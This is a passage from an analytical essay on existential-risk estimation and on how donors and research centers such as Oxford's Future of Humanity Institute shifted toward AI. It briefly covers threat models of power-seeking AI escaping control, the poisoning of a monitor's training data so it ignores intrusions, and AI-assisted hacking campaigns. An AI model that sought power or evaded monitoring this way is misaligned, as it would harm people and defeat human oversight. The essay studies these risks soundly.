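The arguments so far all rely on probabilities that nobody can check against a record of past extinctions. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed how researchers estimate these probabilities in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. They found no single best method, and criticized the field for often citing numbers from poor applications of a method when better ones existed.

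One result from the tournament supports their worry. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower, according to a discussion under the institute's announcement. A staff member replied that the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, since most experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities, but nobody there had tested this.

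The usual defense of estimating is that donors must still divide their money somehow, so a donor who refuses to estimate only hides the estimate. This is true, but it justifies a rough ranking better than it justifies moving most of a field's budget because of a threefold difference. The defense also applies to every risk. Even for nuclear war, where forecasters had almost eighty years of history to work with, one team found that choosing different past cases changed its estimate by a factor of ten or more.

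The philosopher David Thorstad goes further. In a series of blog posts called *Exaggerating the Risks* he argues that leading estimates of existential risk, including those for AI, climate change and engineered pathogens, have far less evidence behind them than such alarming figures need. One of his targets is the researcher Joe Carlsmith, who estimated AI risk by multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities. Carlsmith's first four, as Hadshar quotes them, are:

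- People will be able to build advanced AI systems that plan and act on their own, at a feasible cost, by 2070 (65 percent).
- They will have strong incentives to do so (80 percent).
- It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40 percent).
- Some of these systems will seek power with severe consequences, such as more than $1 trillion in damage (65 percent).

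Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 14 percent, and further steps brought Carlsmith to 5 percent for an existential catastrophe. Laying out the steps lets readers see where they disagree. It also makes the result very sensitive to each estimate, since halving all four cuts the product by a factor of sixteen, to less than 1 percent. Thorstad thinks Carlsmith gives too little reason to expect AI systems to seek power at all. Agreeing with him would be a reason to lower the estimate for AI specifically, which could change how it ranks against other risks.

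In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad makes a different argument, which grants that the risk is high. Suppose every century of human history has the same value *v* and the same chance *r* of ending in extinction, and that a century that ends in extinction contributes nothing. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. With Ord's total of one in six, the future is worth five centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 16.7 to 15 percent, raises that to 5.1. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* gains only *fv*, however high *r* is, because the survivors face the same risk again in the next century.

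Longtermists reply that the danger may be unusually high now and fall later, which would make surviving this century much more valuable. Either way, the calculation treats all causes of extinction alike, so it weakens the case for working to prevent extinction instead of, say, malaria, but doesn't lower AI's priority relative to nuclear war.

The way the experts were selected is another reason to doubt their figures. The institute recruited partly through organizations that work on existential risk, and people who already feared extinction were probably more willing to spend months discussing it. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Williams cautions that even the full group of biology experts is unlikely to represent the field.

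This probably distorts the size of the estimates more than their order. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so a sample of worried people would raise all three estimates. The superforecasters, who had far weaker ties to effective altruism, also ranked AI as the greatest extinction risk. But their forecasting record is on questions that resolve within about two years.

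### Spreading the effort

Given so much uncertainty, many people would rather support work on several risks than concentrate on one. But not knowing who is right is a weaker reason for this than it seems, because averaging the competing estimates can still give a high one. If a donor gives equal weight to the institute's concerned group, at 20 percent, and its skeptics, at 0.12 percent, her estimate is about 10 percent, which is also Ord's figure. That is still half the concerned group's estimate and more than 80 times the skeptics'. Defenders of a portfolio can answer that under deep uncertainty she has no good reason to choose equal weights or any others, and that averaging gives the most influence to whoever offers the highest estimate.

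Diminishing returns are a better reason to divide money among risks, and they follow from the standard argument. If each doubling of spending solves the same share of a problem, and the problems are equally tractable, the good an extra dollar does is proportional to the size of the risk divided by the money already going to it. The world's total budget does the most good when that ratio is the same for every risk, which means dividing the money in proportion to the size of each risk.

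| Estimates used | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| Ord, with AI at a tenth of his figure | 23% | 75% | 2% |
| Experts, extinction | 66% | 22% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 82% | 2% | 16% |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 31% | 12% | 58% |

The shares are rounded and cover only these three risks. A single risk gets the majority in every row, so diminishing returns don't lead to an even split. Diminishing returns do rule out dropping the smaller risks altogether, at least for the world as a whole.

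A center with ten researchers, by contrast, can take everyone else's spending as given. It does the most good where current spending falls furthest short of these shares, which could be nuclear war or pandemics even if its director thinks AI is the greatest danger. Staff expertise also matters. A specialist in crop failure who retrains in AI governance gives up years of knowledge, and may leave work that few others can do for work that many people are already applying to do.

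## AI as a factor that worsens other risks

AI could make a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely, even if no machine escapes human control. The rankings so far treat the risks as separate, with one figure for AI and another for nuclear war. If AI does worsen other risks, work on AI is partly work on those risks, which gives centers another argument for concentrating on it.

### Measuring a risk factor

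In *The Precipice*, Ord distinguishes existential risks from existential risk factors. A risk factor may never destroy humanity's prospects by itself, but it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is war between great powers. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) explain that such a war might not end civilization but could push the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to develop worse ones.

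Ord measures a factor's importance by how far total existential risk would fall if the factor disappeared:

importance of a factor = (total risk with the factor at its present level) − (total risk without the factor)

Toby Ord estimated that great-power war effectively adds more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. That is more than all natural risks combined, and over ten times his figure for nuclear war. A factor that worsens other risks can therefore matter more than many of the dangers usually listed.

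The table applies the formula to AI. All the numbers are invented, and they leave out the risk that AI itself takes control.

| Source of catastrophe this century | With AI | If AI had no effect on it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.5 points |
| Engineered pandemic | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 point |
| Permanent worldwide dictatorship | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| Sum | 5.5% | 3.5% | 2.0 points |

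AI's importance as a risk factor would be about two percentage points in this example. (The exact figure, if the three risks are independent, is 1.9, because adding them counts the cases where two happen together twice.)

AI could also lower any of these risks. If it helped doctors detect outbreaks more than it helped anyone cause them, it would lower the risk of a pandemic. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge that AI could do a lot of this kind of good, but they set out to describe only the harms, so their pathways cannot show whether AI raises total risk.

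### The proposed pathways

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen hypothesize that ordinary AI systems, including those in use in 2022, can raise existential risk without anyone building AGI. They trace seven pathways by which this could happen.

| Pathway | How AI contributes | What it would make worse |
|---|---|---|
| AI arms race | Rival states rush development and neglect other dangers | Uncontrolled AGI, and the response to every other risk |
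| Great-power conflict | Competition over AI raises tension between states | Nuclear and biological weapons |
| Malicious use | AI helps people design pathogens or target false stories | Pandemics and public debate |
| Social media | Recommendation systems spread anger and falsehoods | Pandemics, climate change and political decisions |
| Surveillance | Governments gain knowledge of their citizens and power over them | Lasting repressive regimes |
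| Corporate power | Technology companies gain influence over lawmakers | Political decisions |
| Energy use | Training AI models emits carbon dioxide | Climate change |

The early steps in several of these pathways are well documented. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite research by Steven Feldstein, who found governments using AI surveillance in every major region, in democracies as well as dictatorships. They also point to the false vaccine claims that spread on social media during the COVID-19 pandemic. The later steps are conjecture. Nobody has shown how much a misleading news feed changes the chance of human extinction, which is the number required to apply Ord's formula.

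The link between AI's energy use and climate risk, for example, is weak. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an estimate that training one language model emitted 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, as much as 125 round-trip flights between New York and Beijing. Ten thousand such models would emit three million tonnes, less than a hundredth of one percent of the world's annual emissions. Newer models need far more energy, but AI would have to use a great deal more before its emissions noticeably changed the odds of a climate catastrophe.

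Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively conclude that AI's effect on relations between states deserves the most attention, because it bears on five of the six sources of risk in their diagram. They rightly call this kind of inference speculative. Counting the arrows in a diagram gives a strong influence the same weight as a barely plausible one.

### Nuclear warning and command

A nuclear-armed state relies on satellites and radar to detect an attack, on officers and advisers to interpret the warning, on a leader to decide, and on a communications network to carry the order. AI could affect each of these stages.

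In September 1983 a Soviet satellite early-warning system reported several incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. A better system would produce fewer false alarms, but officers might also be less likely to question them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system checks for an attack every minute and is wrong once in a million checks. It would give a false alarm about every two years. If officers believe one false alarm in a hundred, they will believe one about every 190 years.

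Suppose AI makes the system ten times as accurate, so that false alarms come only every 19 years. If the officers stay just as skeptical, they believe a false alarm about once in 1,900 years. But if they come to trust the system enough to believe one false alarm in five, they believe one about every 95 years, twice as often as without AI. Whether AI makes early warning safer depends on how officers respond to it as well as on its accuracy, and a nuclear specialist is better placed to study their response than someone who knows only the software.

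AI could also shorten the time leaders have to decide. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the last century happening ten times as fast. In their scenario, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert Kennedy later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within a day, they would probably have taken a far riskier course. AI advisers could help by sorting information faster, but they might also lead each side to expect the other to act sooner.

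AI could make a nuclear war more likely even if no government gave it a role in nuclear command. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a state that develops a missile defense effective enough to let it strike first without fearing retaliation. Rivals that saw this coming might attack while they still could.

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not rule out using AI for early warning or to advise leaders, where a person still makes the decision but a machine may determine what information that person sees. States keep most details of these systems secret, so any estimate of how much AI has changed the risk of nuclear war is largely guesswork.

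### Cyberattack on critical systems

To attack a power grid through its computers, someone has to find a weakness, write code that exploits it, move through the network unnoticed, and reach the machines that control the equipment. AI can speed up much of this work. It can also help defenders by watching the network for intruders, and experts disagree about which side gains more. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen find persuasive the arguments that attackers have the advantage.

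Defensive AI can also become a target. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe research on a system that recommended drug doses. When 8 percent of its training data was false, its recommendations changed by more than 75 percent for half of the patients. An attacker who could tamper with a network monitor's training data might similarly train it to ignore an intrusion.

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic said that hackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model for most of the work in an espionage campaign. They targeted about thirty organizations and broke into a few. Causing a global catastrophe would take far more than stealing information, and no attack has come close. Attackers would have to disable essential services in many countries at once, defeat the backups, and keep repair crews from restoring power before food and water ran out.

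War is a more plausible route, because a state that finds intruders in its military network may be unable to tell whether they are spying or preparing an attack. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen likewise treat cyberattacks as a danger only because they worsen relations between states, and do not count them as a primary risk factor.

### A century of change in a decade

Most of these pathways involve AI much like today's, but MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what would happen if AI could do the work of human researchers. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the amount of thinking AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast. Each year, developers train the leading models with about 4.5 times as much computing power as the year before, better algorithms make that power about three times as effective, and improvements after the main training run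 add roughly another factor of three. Together these amount to more than a thirtyfold increase a year.

They argue that if this continues until AI does as much research as people do, the world could see a century of technological progress in under ten years. They think such an "intelligence explosion" is more likely than not this century and may begin within a decade, but accept that progress could stall. They also expect progress to be uneven, faster in mathematics than in drug development, where experiments take time.

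If AI suddenly accelerated technological progress, problems that now seem distant would arrive sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse list new bioweapons, swarms of lethal drones, dictators with loyal robot armies, disputes over resources in space, and the question of what rights digital minds should have. If robots multiplied industrial output many times over, governments could also build far larger nuclear arsenals. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely even after a full-scale war with today's weapons, but much more likely with arsenals many times larger. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen take the present danger more seriously and describe nuclear winter as a possible route to human extinction.

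MacAskill and Moorhouse also reject the argument that work on other risks can wait because a well-behaved superintelligence will solve them. Some dangers may come before any such system can help, and some opportunities to prevent them will close early. For example, two countries might agree to share the benefits of advanced AI while neither knows which will win the race, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards. It also takes years to negotiate treaties and to train the people who must understand them. MacAskill and Moorhouse still think some work can wait, such as searching by hand for drugs that AI may soon find much faster.

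### Does every center need to concentrate on AI?

Even if AI worsens every other risk, centers should not necessarily move their staff to AI. The number of risks a factor affects is a poor guide to how much one more researcher could reduce its harm. In the invented example above, a program that made AI's effect on all three risks a tenth smaller would lower total risk by 0.2 points, while one that cut nuclear risk by a fifth, whatever the cause, would lower it by 0.3 points. A third of that 0.3-point reduction would come from risk that AI had added.

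The same reasoning would favor other factors. Great-power war affects nearly every risk on the list, yet few people would conclude that every center should study only diplomacy. Climate change is another candidate, since droughts and displacement could make states less stable. The level of a factor can also change quickly. Ord later recalled that in 2020, before Russia invaded Ukraine, he had called war between great powers "almost unthinkable" in this decade.

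Adding up factors can also count the same harm more than once. Suppose that AI adds 0.5 points to nuclear risk, all of it by raising tension between states, and that tension from every cause, including AI, adds 0.8 points. The two contributions sum to 1.3 points, but removing both would lower the risk by only 0.8. A similar mistake is possible with Ord's estimates. His 10 percent for AI covers systems that pursue goals of their own, and his 3.3 percent for engineered pandemics presumably already includes pathogens that people make with AI's help. Adding the risk from those pathogens to the AI figure without subtracting it from the pandemic figure would count it twice.

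Studying many of the pathways also requires knowledge that AI specialists don't have, such as how officers treat a false alarm, how a laboratory screens orders for DNA, or which parts of a power grid take months to replace. For AI's effect on nuclear stability, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen refer readers to three volumes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which has studied arms control for decades. A center that replaced its nuclear team with AI researchers could become less able to study this pathway.

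### Starting from the connections

Researchers who study systemic risk start with how dangers are connected instead of first choosing the worst one. They ask what could trigger a disaster, how vulnerable society is to it, and how the damage would spread. They also look for risks that stay hidden until something else goes wrong. For instance, a country that relies on AI to run its farms may do well for years, until the data centers lose power and too few people remember how to run the farms without it.

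This approach favors measures that help in many disasters, such as ALLFED's work on feeding people. It can also include military AI without making AI the main focus. *The Era of Global Risk*, for example, has a chapter by Matthijs Maas, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and Di Cooke on military AI as a contributor to global catastrophic risk, alongside chapters on volcanoes and asteroids, ecological breakdown, and biosecurity.

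A director cannot decide whom to hire from a map of connections alone. Almost everything in a global economy affects almost everything else, so a center that tries to follow every link may finish nothing. Systemic-risk researchers warn that nobody can know the full state of such a system. They eventually have to judge which links matter most, and for that they need rough estimates like Ord's.

### The case for putting AI at the center

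Defenders of the shift can answer that AI differs from other risk factors because it may change the speed of everything else. A nuclear expert who plans for slow changes in arsenals and missile defenses may be unprepared if AI speeds them up. On this view, even people who work on other dangers should set their priorities around AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some measures would help with many problems at once, including unforeseen ones. Their suggestions include training officials to use AI advice and agreeing in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun.

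AI's potential to worsen other risks is a good reason for every program to understand AI, especially if one expects rapid progress soon. It is a weaker reason to close programs on other risks. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that many of the challenges are "not 'about' AI", just as most problems of the Industrial Revolution were not about steam engines, and they call for people with deep knowledge of each challenge. A center could follow their advice by asking its nuclear specialists to study the use of AI in early-warning systems. It would then publish more on AI while keeping all its nuclear specialists.

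## How donors moved money toward AI

Most broad-mandate centers depend on a handful of donors, so donors are an obvious possible cause of the shift toward AI. At the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which has published an unusually full account of its income, interest in AI came before most of the funding for it. Donors had more influence on how large the AI work became than on the institute's initial interest.

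### How a grant changes an agenda

A restricted grant pays for one agreed subject. Around 2013 Amlin, a company that insures other insurers, told the Oxford institute it was worried that insurers relied on the same few models of catastrophe risk, so a flaw in one model could hurt many of them at once. Amlin paid the institute £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 to study these shared weaknesses, and the researchers developed a scoring system for them. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit", and the institute later handed it over to a collaboration with another Oxford group. The institute would probably never have taken up the subject without Amlin's money.

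A call for proposals lets a funder influence research before anyone applies, because researchers who need money consider whether they can answer the questions it publishes. In early 2025 the technical AI safety team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) concluded that its field was short of money and people but no longer of useful research ideas. It published a detailed list of research directions and invited applications. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the call helped raise its spending on technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants.

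A funder that lets recipients choose their own subjects still decides who gets the money. Coefficient Giving gave its early AI grantees a lot of freedom, partly because nobody yet knew which approaches would work. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a summer program that some students with ties to a Stanford group were running as a side project. The first cohort had five fellows. The program, now called MATS, takes around 100 fellows at a time, several times a year. The students came up with the idea, but the program could hardly have grown so large without outside money.

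Donors' influence is hardest to detect in how applicants describe their work. A nuclear specialist who wants to study early-warning radar can call the project "AI and nuclear stability". She may still do the study she had planned, but if the funder expects the work to match the title, the research changes too. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens at the broad-mandate centers.

The Oxford institute did something similar in its early years, though the pressure then was away from AI. Staff wrote the papers on human enhancement that they had promised the European Union, and used the project to protect time for questions they cared about more. Sandberg quotes an early appeal to donors in which the institute said it lacked unrestricted money and so had to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work. Conventional academic funding can therefore distort a center's priorities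 as much as a rich donor can.

### The Oxford institute's income

According to Sandberg, the institute got 60 percent of its funding between 2005 and 2016 from the Oxford Martin School, 20 percent from Amlin and 20 percent from private donors. It received much larger sums after the success of *Superintelligence*.

| Period | Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2012 | Oxford Martin School | £1.3 million | Starting the institute and keeping it running |
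| 2012 to 2014 | Oxford Martin School | £1.2 million | Effects of future technologies |
| Before 2016 | Private individuals | £760,000 | Various |
| 2013 to 2016 | Amlin | £0.9 million | Shared risks in insurance models |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million | AI safety |
| After 2014 | European Research Council | €2 million | Decisions under extreme uncertainty |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | General support |
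| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million | AI, biosecurity, general strategy and training |

The first four rows total just over £4 million and closely match the 60/20/20 split, so the split seems to leave out the European Union's enhancement project and the Future of Life Institute's grants. The institute's grants were worth about £1.2 million at 2015 exchange rates, more than Amlin's whole contribution.

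The institute's turn to AI began while the Martin School was its main funder. Sandberg dates it to a conference in January 2011, four years before the Future of Life Institute's grants and six before Open Philanthropy's general support. The Martin School's second grant funded a research program on long-range technological change, a subject broad enough to include AI. Vincent Müller, a philosopher who joined because of that program, was responsible for much of the success of the institute's AI conferences. The program also produced a widely quoted estimate that automation might threaten 47 percent of jobs.

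An AI safety initiative named after the investor Alexander Tamas was running before the institute's two AI research centers opened in 2016, so at least one private donor appears to have backed AI safety work before the largest funders did.

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, funded mostly by a $10 million gift from Elon Musk, were for AI safety alone, so researchers at broad-mandate centers could get this money only by working on AI. The European Research Council's grant paid for research on how to make better decisions than the precautionary principle allows when the probabilities are unknown. That problem arises with almost any catastrophic risk, so the grant did not restrict researchers to AI.

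The 2018 award was about three times the total of the table's first four rows. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* gives the maximum as £13,428,434 over three years, for work on AI, biosecurity and macrostrategy (the study of which large-scale choices matter most for the long-term future). The largest parts were for a training program for young researchers and for staff in biosecurity and AI governance. Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute's biosecurity work in 2016, a year before it gave the institute general support. Counting the whole 2018 award as AI money would exaggerate the shift.

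The 2018 award only partly fits Sandberg's description of this funding as "generous and unrestricted". Staff could set up their own groups with wide autonomy, and did so in biosafety and population ethics as well as AI. But the award had named purposes, and part of it depended on successful hiring. Open Philanthropy's grant page lists $12,250,810 as committed, roughly 70 percent of the maximum at 2018 exchange rates.

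Much of the money went unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy had little administrative capacity for hiring and, from 2020, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. A chart of grants by award date would show a huge expansion in 2018, but only part of it took place.

### Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity budgets

The best recent figures are from the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving. They appear in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), except for the line on technical AI safety alone, which comes from the CEO's letter.

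| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |
| AI dollars per biosecurity dollar | 5.6 | 5.4 | Not comparable |
| Technical AI safety alone | $46 million | $157 million | Not given |

The 2026 figures for AI and biosecurity cannot yet be compared fairly, because the AI figure is a forecast for the whole year and the biosecurity figure covers only part of it.

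AI's share of combined AI and biosecurity funding barely changed between 2024 and 2025, going from about 85 to 84 percent, because both budgets slightly more than doubled. AI funding rose by $183 million and biosecurity funding by $35 million, so the gap between them widened from $138 million to $286 million. Biosecurity groups could apply for twice as much grant money, but they were competing for staff with AI groups whose funding had grown by five times as many dollars.

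These figures are evidence against the simplest version of crowding out, in which a funder pays for AI by cutting biosecurity. They do not show how much biosecurity would have received if Coefficient Giving had never taken up AI. The funder must also have favored AI before 2024, since it was already spending more than five times as much on AI that year.

The category's scope is also unclear. Its name doesn't mention policy, although Coefficient Giving has staff working on AI policy in Washington and ran a separate call, *Request for Proposals*, for work on AI governance, law and international coordination. If the total excludes those grants, the true ratio is higher. For instance, another $50 million for governance in 2025 would have raised it from 5.4 to 6.2. Fieldbuilding may have the opposite effect, since it can include training for work on other risks, such as the University of Chicago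 fellowship on existential risk that Open Philanthropy funded in 2025.

Funding moved sharply toward AI if only technical AI safety is counted, while the broader definition of AI work shows a stable balance with biosecurity. Technical AI safety received 1.5 times as much as biosecurity in 2024 and 2.4 times as much in 2025. If the $351 million category includes those grants, as its name suggests, the rest of the AI budget grew more slowly than biosecurity funding.

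Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, at most about a third of it to AI. It also funds global health and farm animal welfare, and its budgets for both are growing in 2026. A donor can shift its catastrophic-risk work toward AI while most of its money goes to other causes.

The jump expected in 2026 surprised Coefficient Giving itself. In March its CEO, Alexander Berger, warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically this year, but in August alone the funder committed $352 million across its AI portfolio, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some of this money will pay for work over several years. Its grantmakers recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for the safety laboratory Redwood Research.

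### Jaan Tallinn's fund and the collapse of FTX

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is smaller and leans more heavily toward AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the 89 organizations in that year's round by cause, using their websites. For organizations that worked on two causes, it averaged a low and a high estimate for each cause.

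| Cause | Average | Low to high | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $29.4 million | $28.2 million to $30.6 million | 86% |
| Biosecurity | $2.6 million | $2.3 million to $2.9 million | 7% |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.16 million | $0.03 million to $0.29 million | 0.5% |
| Everything else | $2.1 million | $1.3 million to $2.9 million | 6% |

AI received more than eleven times as much as biosecurity, about twice the ratio at Coefficient Giving. All other global catastrophic risks, including nuclear war, together received about 0.5% of the money. The low estimate for them is $30,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the same amount for ALLFED, which works on food after a disaster.

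How much the fund has shifted over time is less certain. The count's author had the impression that earlier rounds gave more to nuclear risk and general disaster preparedness, and that AI got the largest share but not a majority, but did not count those rounds in the same detail. The 2025 count classified each organization by its last two years of work, because many earlier grantees had recently moved to AI. Part of the shift therefore comes from the same organizations changing their subject. Since the count relied on websites, it could not distinguish groups that had changed their research from groups that had only rewritten their descriptions.

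Tallinn relies partly on evaluators to choose which organizations to fund. In 2025 twelve evaluators estimated how much good each extra dollar would do at each organization and revised their estimates as they talked. Tallinn then decided how much to defer to each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts. The evaluators included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Researchers therefore helped decide which other researchers' work Tallinn would fund. Applicants also had a good idea of his priorities, which according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI.

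The fund is trying a broader approach in 2026. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* describes themed rounds alongside the main one, including one on climate change with a budget of $2 million to $4 million. Even the lower figure is twelve times what catastrophic risks other than AI and biosecurity received in 2025, though climate projects don't necessarily address catastrophic risks.

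The FTX Future Fund, another funder with broad interests, started in early 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues. It supported AI safety, biosecurity and other work on the long-term future. When FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honor many of its grants.

The collapse left the centers more dependent on the remaining donors, who strongly favored AI. But its effect on their priorities is hard to isolate. The Future Fund was a major backer of AI safety, so its failure took money away from AI too, and ChatGPT came out in the same month.

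Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That will be difficult in AI safety, because Coefficient Giving expects to commit about thirty times as much to AI in 2026 as the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all causes in 2025.

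### Money from AI companies

AI companies have begun to produce donors, though most of the money has not yet been given out. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds a roughly $130 billion stake in the company. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation plans to invest at least $1 billion in 2026, compared with about $7.6 million in grants in 2024. It has also pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", but without a time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

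Only part of this money is for catastrophic risk. The resilience program covers AI model safety and preparedness for natural and AI-enabled biological threats, but it also covers making AI tools safer for children. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets that could help researchers treat disease. Two weeks later, the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) listed $50 million for 163 American community nonprofits. By comparison, the company gave $7.5 million in February to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent AI safety research created by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI promised not to influence which projects the fund selects.

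The sums promised at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, are even larger. The company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and the company matches its employees' gifts of shares. Anthropic is also putting 5 percent of its shares into a new fund. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, the fund could support nonprofits, pay money directly to specific groups of people, or respond to AI's effects on jobs.

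None of the centers can budget for this money yet. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, according to *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026), a report in the Turkish newspaper Takvim that cites the company's listing documents. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. The value of the shares is also unstable. Within a week of the offering, Anthropic was worth little more than $1 trillion, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, and at that price the founders' pledges would be worth less than $80 billion.

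It is also unclear how much of the Anthropic employees' money would go to AI safety. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that effective altruism will have an outsized influence on where they give, and reports that nearly 30 of them registered for a single effective altruism conference. (The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.) But many effective altruists give to global health and animal welfare, and charities in both fields are courting Anthropic's staff.

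Coefficient Giving cites the expected money as one reason it is spending faster now, since organizations need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums well. Its main backers, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic. KSL reports that they moved their stake into a nonprofit last year so they wouldn't profit personally. As AI companies grow, more wealth goes to people who already think AI is the most important issue, so AI's share of donations can rise even if no donor changes their mind.

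### Did the donors lead or follow?

The history of the Oxford institute supports the view that donors followed the researchers. Bostrom was already working on what became *Superintelligence* when the institute hired its first two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Sandberg is an insider, but the dates of conferences and hires are easy to check. The big AI grants came later and went to people who had already decided to focus on AI.

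The staff's choices when grants had fewer restrictions also support this view. After Open Philanthropy's grants, they started several groups, of which AI governance became the largest. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some of the staff had joined on grants for AI alone, and anyone hoping for a renewal had reason to consider the donor's interests.

Donors who fund work that researchers have already begun can still cause a shift, because they choose which work to fund. The Oxford institute also had people working on brain emulation and extraterrestrial intelligence, but neither subject attracted comparable sums. Its AI governance program received part of the 2017 grant and a large part of the 2018 award. Without that money, the researchers would probably still have written about AI, but there would have been far fewer of them.

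Grantmakers and researchers also overlap. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the 2018 award for Open Philanthropy, had co-written a report for the Oxford institute four years earlier, and he later led the FTX Future Fund. Andrew Snyder-Beattie left the institute and now runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity program. When a former colleague approves a grant, the donor and the researchers may share a view because they developed it together.

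Donors and researchers may also have both been reacting to the technology. Coefficient Giving attributes its recent urgency to faster AI progress, the spread of AI systems that write software, and the revenue of AI companies, all of which researchers could see too. Better AI systems had also made it easier to run useful safety experiments, which would have attracted both groups even if neither had influenced the other.

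The claim that donors merely follow existing teams fits 2026 less well than 2011. Coefficient Giving now encourages its grantees to bring it bigger plans and has started a project to find founders for new AI safety organizations. It approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for a new research organization called Resolution. Twelve days after a first conversation, it also approved an initial $10 million toward an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Berger warns funders against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". Some of these new organizations had no team until a funder offered to pay for one, so the money cannot simply have followed an existing team.

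## How staff and research agendas moved at Oxford and Cambridge

The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge studied many of the same dangers and sometimes shared staff. But AI became the Oxford institute's top priority, while the Cambridge center seems to have kept studying a wider range of subjects, perhaps because a second center nearby could take on much of the AI work.

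### From human enhancement to AI

In its first years, the Oxford institute worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, such as whether healthy people should take drugs that improve memory. Although it was small, it produced 40 journal papers and five books between November 2005 and July 2007. The university's expectations shaped some of this work, because academics from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels and it had to hire people whose research they would recognize.

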